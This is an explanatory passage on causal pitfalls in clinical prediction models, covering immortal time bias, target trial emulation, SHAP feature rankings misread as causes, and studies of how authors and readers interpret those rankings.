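A study that adjusts for the right confounders can still be biased by how it handles timing. Suppose 1,000 patients join a study, and half are due to start a useless drug after six months. In both halves, 10% of the patients die in the first six months, and 10% of the survivors die in the next six. A researcher then classifies everyone who ever took the drug as a user. The 50 patients who died before their planned first dose count as non-users, so 45 of 450 users die (10%), compared with 145 of 550 non-users (26%). The drug appears to cut deaths by more than half. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because patients had to survive the first six months to be counted as users.

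Target trial emulation can prevent such errors. Researchers write down the randomised trial they would run if they could, including who could join, which treatments they would compare, when follow-up would start and what they would measure. They then copy each part as closely as the records allow, adjusting for confounders because they cannot randomise. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) recommend that eligibility, treatment assignment and follow-up all start at the moment of the treatment decision. In the example, follow-up would start at six months for everyone still alive, and 10% of each group would die.

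For the Indonesian kidney data, a target trial would start follow-up on the day a doctor chose between insulin and another drug, instead of counting later prescriptions. This would fix the timing, but confounding by indication would remain because the blood sugar measurements are missing.

### Risk with a treatment and without it

A doctor choosing a treatment wants to know the patient's risk with it and without it. Van Geloven and colleagues explain in *Annals of Internal Medicine* why ordinary risk models rarely provide either number. They attribute the errors, which they call causal blind spots, to how researchers handle patients who were already on the treatment when the data were collected.

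Some researchers include the treatment as a feature. PREDICT, a model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, includes blood pressure medication. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes the medication and has a systolic pressure of 120, it predicts a five-year cardiovascular risk of 15%. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the predicted risk to 11%, but she would not get that reduction by stopping the medication. People on the medication usually had hypertension before they started it, and the model has no feature for an earlier diagnosis.

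Others train the model only on untreated patients. For the same woman, this would again give about 11%, because untreated people with her readings are mostly healthier than she is. Including only treated patients is also common. In a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes of a form of life support, every study included only patients who received it, although 11 aimed to help doctors decide who should receive it.

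A prediction model that ignores treatment estimates risk under whatever care the patients received. QRISK3 did not account for statins that people started during follow-up, so some people may have a low score because similar patients later took statins. Their risk without statins might not be low, and a doctor deciding whether to prescribe statins needs to know that risk.

The same confusion affected public policy during the pandemic. A model of COVID-19 deaths among 17 million British adults estimated a lower risk for smokers than for non-smokers. The model also included lung diseases, which smoking causes, so it attributed part of smoking's harm to those diseases. The researchers warned against interpreting the result causally, but policymakers at first thought smoking was protective, and France nearly left smokers out of its shielding measures.

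Models for prediction under interventions estimate a patient's risk under each treatment option. Researchers specify the options and when the decision happens, then use causal methods to adjust for confounding. The features that the doctor enters can differ from the confounders. If income and blood pressure are both confounders, researchers need both to estimate a drug's effect, but the finished model could use blood pressure alone. Van Geloven and colleagues note that purely predictive methods may give valid answers only with trial data, and that trials are often too small or selective for this.

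### Why one fair comparison does not fix the ranking

A model like this can support a causal claim about the treatment, but interpreting its other features the same way would be the Table 2 fallacy. In the insulin example, adjusting for severity gives the correct effect of insulin. But the 20 points of extra kidney disease among severe patients may partly reflect age. The researcher had no reason to adjust for age if it did not influence who got insulin.

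A SHAP ranking of the model would list the one causal entry among the rest, and might well put it near the bottom. Suppose half of the patients take a statin that lowers their risk by 2 percentage points, and half are over 60, which is associated with a risk 15 points higher. If the two are independent, the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.01 for the statin and 0.075 for age, so age ranks higher even though the statin is the one a doctor can prescribe.

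Ranking ten features by their effects would take ten analyses, each with its own confounders and its own starting time.

### Who benefits from a treatment

Some newer importance measures rank features by how much they change a treatment's effect. Drug researchers call a feature *prognostic* if it is associated with the outcome whatever the treatment, and *predictive*, in a narrower sense than usual, if the treatment's effect varies with it (Svensson, Hermansson and colleagues, 2025, *Overview and practical recommendations on using Shapley Values for identifying predictive biomarkers*).

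Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack from 30% to 25% in older patients and from 10% to 5% in younger ones. Age is prognostic but not predictive, because the drug lowers risk by 5 percentage points in both groups. Now suppose a gene variant doesn't affect risk in untreated patients, but the drug halves the risk in carriers and does nothing for anyone else. An ordinary ranking from untreated patients would put age first and give the variant no importance, while a ranking by benefit would reverse this.

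Svensson and colleagues first use the features to estimate each patient's benefit from treatment, then train a boosting model to reproduce those estimates and calculate SHAP values for that model. They warn that choosing patients by a feature that is only prognostic is likely to overstate how much those patients gain.

*Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke, 2026) develops a statistical test of whether a feature helps predict how a treatment's effect varies between people. It applies the test to 597 previously infected people in a COVID-19 vaccine trial, using the vaccine's effect on antibody levels after 43 days. Two features, country and starting antibody level, were important according to both the Shapley measure and a measure that uses one feature at a time. People who began with fewer antibodies gained more, perhaps because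 the body limits how many it makes.

Because the trial assigned the vaccine at random, its effect on antibodies has a causal interpretation, although leaving out people who missed a dose weakens that interpretation slightly. The trial did not randomize the features. The vaccine's effect was largest in Ghana and the United States, but moving to Ghana would not improve anyone's response. Morzywołek and colleagues suggest that country reflects which variant people had caught before. Even a sound ranking of the features that predict who benefits can therefore include proxies, which is not a problem when choosing whom to vaccinate.

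### Assumptions that data cannot confirm

Critics of these methods rightly point out that no test on the records can show that researchers measured every confounder. Van de Wiel and colleagues add that computing causal Shapley values requires knowing whether correlated features affect each other or share a hidden cause. Clinical researchers often don't know this, and the answer may be a mixture of the two. The word "causal" in a method's name may also lead readers to trust the result more than its assumptions justify.

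Reading an ordinary ranking as a list of causes also requires assumptions, which Dillon and colleagues consider often unrealistic, and the ranking doesn't show what they are. In a causal analysis the assumptions are written down, so a kidney specialist can object to a particular arrow in the causal diagram or name a missing confounder.

Researchers can also calculate how badly the assumption of no hidden factors would have to fail to explain an association. If a feature has no effect and one hidden factor explains the whole association, that factor must be more common among patients with the feature than among those without it, by at least the ratio of the two groups' risks. In the 1950s, epidemiologists used this argument against the idea that a gene explained why smokers get lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of nonsmokers, so the gene would have to be at least nine times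 as common among them, and nobody could find such a gene.

The argument leads to a different conclusion for insulin. In the example above, insulin users had 1.9 times the risk of non-users, so a hidden factor would have to be at least 1.9 times as common among users to explain the whole difference. Severe diabetes was four times as common among users. Doctors who prescribe insulin would find a gap of that size quite believable, so a study that did not measure severity could not show that insulin harms the kidneys.

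## How authors report rankings and how readers take them

Most published rankings come without a trial, a genetic study or a list of confounders. Readers' conclusions therefore depend largely on how the authors describe the ranking and on what the readers already believe.

### How common rankings are

*What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reviews 190 studies that used machine learning and health records to predict surgical outcomes. Of these, 56 (29.5%) used a method to explain their models, usually by scoring the features. SHAP was the most common (26 studies), followed by impurity scores such as Gini gain (16), regression coefficients (10) and perturbation methods such as permutation importance (3). The review covers studies up to June 2023, so the share using such methods may have grown since.

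The practice varies between diseases. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review, found that only 16 of 169 studies used an explanation method, and seven of those 16 used SHAP. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* counted 64 studies of sepsis in intensive care that explained their models, mostly with a ranking for the whole population. The features highlighted most often include age, lactate and exposure to vasopressors, which doctors give to raise dangerously low blood pressure. The rank of vasopressors is therefore open to the same confounding by indication as insulin's. The sepsis review found few studies that connected their rankings to treatment decisions.

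Published rankings often leave out information that careful readers need. *CLE-SH* (2024), which introduces software for describing SHAP results in words, surveyed recent medical papers and found that 81.8% had no dependence plot, which shows how a feature's SHAP value changes with the feature's value. Such a plot could show, for example, whether risk rises steadily with blood pressure or only above a certain level. Many papers also show only part of the ranking, and only 15% of these had used a feature selection method. The others may have stopped at a round number such as 10 or 20.

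### Causal wording in prediction papers

The best estimate of how often medical authors treat predictors as causes comes from Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction or causality?*. They checked 180 observational studies, published from January 2018 in leading journals in six medical fields, for confusion between prediction and the search for causes. They classed 47 of the studies as prediction research. In 14 of these (30%), the authors interpreted the predictors causally, often by pointing out which ones people could change and suggesting that changing them would improve patients' prospects. One paper on a dementia risk score described a high BMI as protective.

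With only 47 studies, the true share could plausibly be between 19% and 44%. One researcher made most of the judgements and consulted a colleague in doubtful cases. Ramspek and colleagues expect the problem to be more common in less prominent journals. Their sample dates from shortly after Lundberg and Lee named SHAP, so it probably reflects mainly how authors interpret regression models, not SHAP rankings.

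The mistake also occurs in reverse. Of 127 studies that aimed to find causes, 25 chose the variables to adjust for by how well they predicted the outcome, which can lead to adjusting for mediators and colliders. Papers that mixed up the two aims were less likely to list an epidemiology department among their authors' affiliations (22%, compared with 43% for the other papers).

A larger and more recent survey, *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024), examined 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. It found that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the real relationship between the features and the outcome, and not only about the model. For example, a paper could move from saying that a feature raises the *predicted* chance that a customer will leave to saying that it raises the actual chance. The rate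 was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the other 125. This category is broader than Ramspek and colleagues' because it includes claims about association as well as cause.

*Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, a 2026 article on medical research methods, reports that readers often take important features to be causes of disease and that authors may describe them this way without noticing, but it gives no figures.

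Choosing milder words may not solve the problem. Haber (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, describes a project that screened 1,170 articles from 18 prominent health journals. Reviewers judged that the wording of 52% of abstracts moderately or strongly implied that an exposure caused an outcome, although the most common linking word was "associate". More than half of the reviewers thought that even "association" implied some causation. In 44.5% of the articles, the recommendations for action implied more causation than the sentences that reported the findings. Most of these articles were about particular exposures, not prediction models, but a paper that ranks features can also give advice that implies more causation than its results do.

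*Systematic review finds "Spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (2023) examines "spin", the overstatement of results, in 152 clinical prediction studies that used machine learning. In 74 of 133 main texts (56%), the authors recommended clinical use without having tested the model on outside data. These figures concern the model's accuracy, not causal wording, so they don't show how often authors misread a ranking.

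### Disclaimers and the advice that follows them

Recent papers often state, correctly, that SHAP values do not show causal effects. Some of the same papers then describe or use the top features as if they were causes.

Abegaz and Frietze (2026), in *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, studied American patients who started GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, for diabetes or obesity. They warn against a causal reading four times, twice in the captions of their SHAP plots. For example, they tell readers not to interpret the predictors as "causal determinants of treatment response". In their conclusion, however, they call body measurements "central determinants" of weight improvement, and the duration of diabetes, starting HbA1c and treatment-related factors "key drivers" of blood sugar control.

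Abegaz and Frietze interpret some features carefully. They suggest that insulin and sulfonylureas (an older type of diabetes drug) are often signs of more advanced disease, and they don't advise anyone to stop taking these drugs. The uses they propose are mostly identifying patients who are likely to respond and monitoring others earlier, which a good prediction can support.

The interpretation of body weight is a bigger problem. The model predicted whether a patient's BMI would be below 30 about six months after starting the drug, and its top two features were starting BMI and starting weight, with lower values predicting success. A patient who starts at 31 needs to lose about 3% of body weight to get below 30, while one who starts at 45 needs to lose a third. The paper also lists no rule excluding people already below 30. Starting BMI averaged 37.4, with a standard deviation of 7.9, so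 if it followed a bell curve, about 17% of patients would have started below 30. Only 21% of patients counted as improved, and many of them may have lost little or no weight.

Abegaz and Frietze nevertheless suggest that lower body fat may make patients respond better to the drugs, although they cite a meta-analysis of trials that found more weight loss in heavier patients. When they redefined success as losing at least 5% of body weight, the best AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.72. They repeat the disclaimer about causes four times, but it does not mention that the top two features largely reflect how they defined the outcome.

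Kassaw, Muluneh and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive modeling and socioeconomic determinants of diarrhea in children under five*, go further by basing policy advice on a ranking. They trained a random forest on survey data from 4,638 children in the Amhara region of Ethiopia to predict which had had diarrhoea in the previous two weeks. They concede that causal effects are hard to interpret from such a model, but recommend programmes that improve mothers' access to wealth, education, better cooking fuel and a good working environment, all of which correspond to features in their SHAP ranking. The table uses the survey's counts to compare the groups they describe as protected with other children.

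| Feature | Group described as protected | Had diarrhoea | Comparison group | Had diarrhoea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent respiratory infection | No | 8.7% | Yes | 36.4% |
| Household wealth | Richest | 10.3% | Poorest | 8.2% |
| Mother's education | Higher | 9.7% | None | 9.2% |
| Mother's work | Not working | 9.9% | Working | 10.2% |
| Cooking fuel | Electricity | 6.7% | Wood | 10.1% |
| Wasting (low weight for height) | No | 9.7% | Yes | 12.8% |

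Diarrhoea was slightly more common in the richest households than in the poorest, and slightly more common among children of highly educated mothers than among those whose mothers had no schooling. The model takes other features into account, so the direction of its associations can differ from these simple comparisons, but the data offer little support for the advice on wealth and education. The model also associated mothers not working with lower risk, which does not fit well with a recommendation to improve their access to work. As the paper notes, diarrhoea can cause weight loss, so wasting may be partly a consequence. Programmes against poverty may well reduce diarrhoea, but other evidence is needed to support them.

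In contrast, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, give advice that is consistent with their disclaimer. Their model predicts live births from 7,773 rounds of egg collection at a Chinese fertility clinic, and its top features are the woman's age and embryo quality. They write that a high SHAP importance is no evidence that changing the feature would change the chance of a birth. For practice, they suggest that clinics that want to make such predictions give priority to recording the model's eight features.

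The warning is useful here because the embryo quality score also depends on how many embryos are transferred. The highest score requires transferring two good embryos, so someone who read the ranking as causal might conclude that doctors should transfer two, which makes twins more likely.

Some papers disclaim causal conclusions and use causal language in the same section. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a 2026 study of brain haemorrhage, says that SHAP "does not infer causality" under the heading "SHAP and causal inference analysis". Gupta and colleagues made a similar slip in their obesity paper when they ruled out causal conclusions and then described certain features as contributing most to obesity. These papers are not a random sample, so they can't show how often a disclaimer conflicts with the advice after it.

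### Experiments on readers

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether explaining a prediction changes what people believe about causes. In their first experiment, 93 people from the UK and Ireland advised an imaginary friend who wanted a higher salary. Some of the nine factors they considered plausibly raise pay, such as an advanced degree. Others are irrelevant, such as owning an office plant, or are more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse.

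The control group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group also read an explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how well each factor predicts salary, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom act on it.

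People who read the explanations were more willing to recommend action than either of the other groups. They did not rate the factors as better predictors than people who had seen only the prediction did, so the explanations had changed their views about what Tom should do and not about what goes with a high salary. The effect was small overall and absent for education and employment sector, which people already considered worth acting on.

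The second experiment, with 271 people, found the same effect and tested a warning. About half read a note that a factor correlated with a higher salary does not necessarily cause it. For those who had heard about the AI system, the note added that such systems learn correlations. Among people who saw explanations, the warning lowered their willingness to recommend action to about the level of people who saw only the prediction.

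These results apply only partly to rankings. A sentence that begins "if Tom had rented a penthouse" describes a change and its result, so it invites action more directly than a bar chart does. The participants were also members of the public thinking about salaries, not doctors reading about kidney disease. But Tešić and Hahn expect explanations to influence people at least as much on unfamiliar subjects, where their own views are weaker.

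A list of features alone may also be enough to make people more willing to recommend action. In the second experiment, people who knew only the AI's factors and its prediction were more willing to do so than the control group (p = 0.02). The first experiment found no such difference (p = 0.74), but it had only about 30 people per group. The researchers had told these participants that they did not know how much each factor mattered to the system, which is the information a ranking provides.

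The warning in the experiment was also much harder to miss than most disclaimers in medical papers. Participants saw it on its own page and again before answering the questions. A sentence in the limitations section may have less effect, especially on people who read only the abstract.

Other experiments used feature scores that each explained one prediction rather than a whole population. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, worked with job counsellors at a European public employment agency. An algorithm estimated each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment, and the counsellors could accept or change the estimate. Counsellors at three job centres also saw the six most influential features by SHAP, while those at three others did not. The counsellors who saw the features became relatively more confident in the final assessment when the list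 included factors they seemed to treat as strong causes.

The researchers had inferred these beliefs from the counsellors' decisions. They argue that an explanation such as "high risk because the person is over 56" is easy to mistake for a statement about the labour market. However, they measured confidence, not causal belief, and they randomised only six centres, so differences between the centres could have affected the result.

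Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in *Expl(AI)ned*, measured beliefs more directly. Participants in an online game decided whether to lend money to borrowers after seeing up to ten of each borrower's personal characteristics. Some also saw LIME scores for how much each characteristic contributed to an AI's prediction of repayment. The scores changed how much weight participants gave to each characteristic and which ones they considered relevant. Participants adjusted their beliefs unevenly, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias. Relevance in this game means usefulness for predicting repayment, so the study shows that feature scores can change beliefs about association. It did not measure beliefs about what would happen if a borrower's characteristics changed.

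*Outcome-Explorer* (2021) comes closer to that question by comparing SHAP with a tool that shows people a causal diagram of the model. People using SHAP made an average of 5.68 changes to variables that had no effect on the outcome, compared with 3.00 for people using the diagram. This is consistent with SHAP users taking a feature's score as a sign that changing it would help. However, the diagram tool's developers ran the comparison, and the outcome was a model's decision rather than a disease.

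The closest evidence about medical readers is older and concerns a regression model. Ramspek and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 435 people at an international conference on blood transfusion. 60% agreed with a causal interpretation of a prediction model that had selected its variables automatically, and 40% thought the method was a valid way to adjust for confounding. At least a fifth of respondents therefore accepted the causal interpretation without believing that the method dealt with confounding.

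None of these studies showed people a population-level ranking and asked what would happen if a feature changed. Researchers could easily test this by showing doctors the ranking from the Indonesian kidney model, with or without a warning, and asking whether taking a patient off insulin would lower the risk of kidney disease. Doctors would probably answer correctly about insulin because they know why patients take it. An unfamiliar blood marker would be a harder test, and a more realistic one for a paper that claims a discovery.

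### What clinicians accept

Studies with clinicians have mostly measured trust and acceptance. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about six imaginary cases before and after seeing advice from a computer system. They accepted the advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when they saw the result alone or with SHAP values. Acceptance correlated with trust, satisfaction and ease of use.

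This suggests that doctors want medical reasons and not only a list of scores. The Dutch clinicians whom Röber and colleagues interviewed liked such scores, but mainly for their speed and simplicity. Neither finding shows that clinicians interpret the scores correctly. If someone writes a clinical explanation after seeing the ranking, it could even make a causal misreading more likely.

Researchers who develop explanation methods seldom test them on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers from all fields and found 128 (0.7%) with any human evaluation. The keyword search may have missed some, but even several times as many would be a small share.

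### Guidelines and wording

Reporting guidelines could discourage causal claims only if authors used them, and the surveys suggest that few did. Authors reported following a guideline in 11 of the 180 studies that Ramspek and colleagues reviewed. None named TRIPOD, which had been available for three years. In the later review of spin, 13 of 152 machine-learning studies cited a guideline.

Fu and colleagues report that they followed TRIPOD+AI, the version of TRIPOD for machine learning. Their paper handles causal claims well, but one paper is not enough to show that the guideline was the reason. They also rated their study with PROBAST, a tool for judging the risk of bias in prediction models. Its four domains (participants, predictors, outcome and analysis) concern how researchers built and tested the model, so a study could do well on all four and still present its top features as causes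 in the discussion.

Advice on explaining models can also encourage people to read too much into rankings. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* recommends using SHAP to identify clinical features once researchers have chosen a good model, and checking the results with other methods such as LIME and permutation importance. One of its examples is a model of 52,554 intensive-care patients with *E. coli* infections, in which sedative use was among the most influential features. Agreement among several methods would be good evidence that the model relies on the sedative entry, but it would not show whether sedatives harm these patients or doctors give them to the sickest.

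Ramspek and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of using different words for different aims. They would reserve "risk factor" and "causal factor" for research into causes, and "predictor" and "prognostic factor" for prediction. They also advise authors to state at the start whether their question is causal, predictive or descriptive, and journals to include methodologists among their reviewers. The experiments with lay readers suggest that choosing the right word may not be enough, so it also helps to name the outcome exactly. For the GLP-1 study, "body measurements were central determinants of weight improvement" could become "the model relied most on starting BMI and weight to predict whether a patient's BMI would be below 30 six months later". Most readers would then see why those two features came first.
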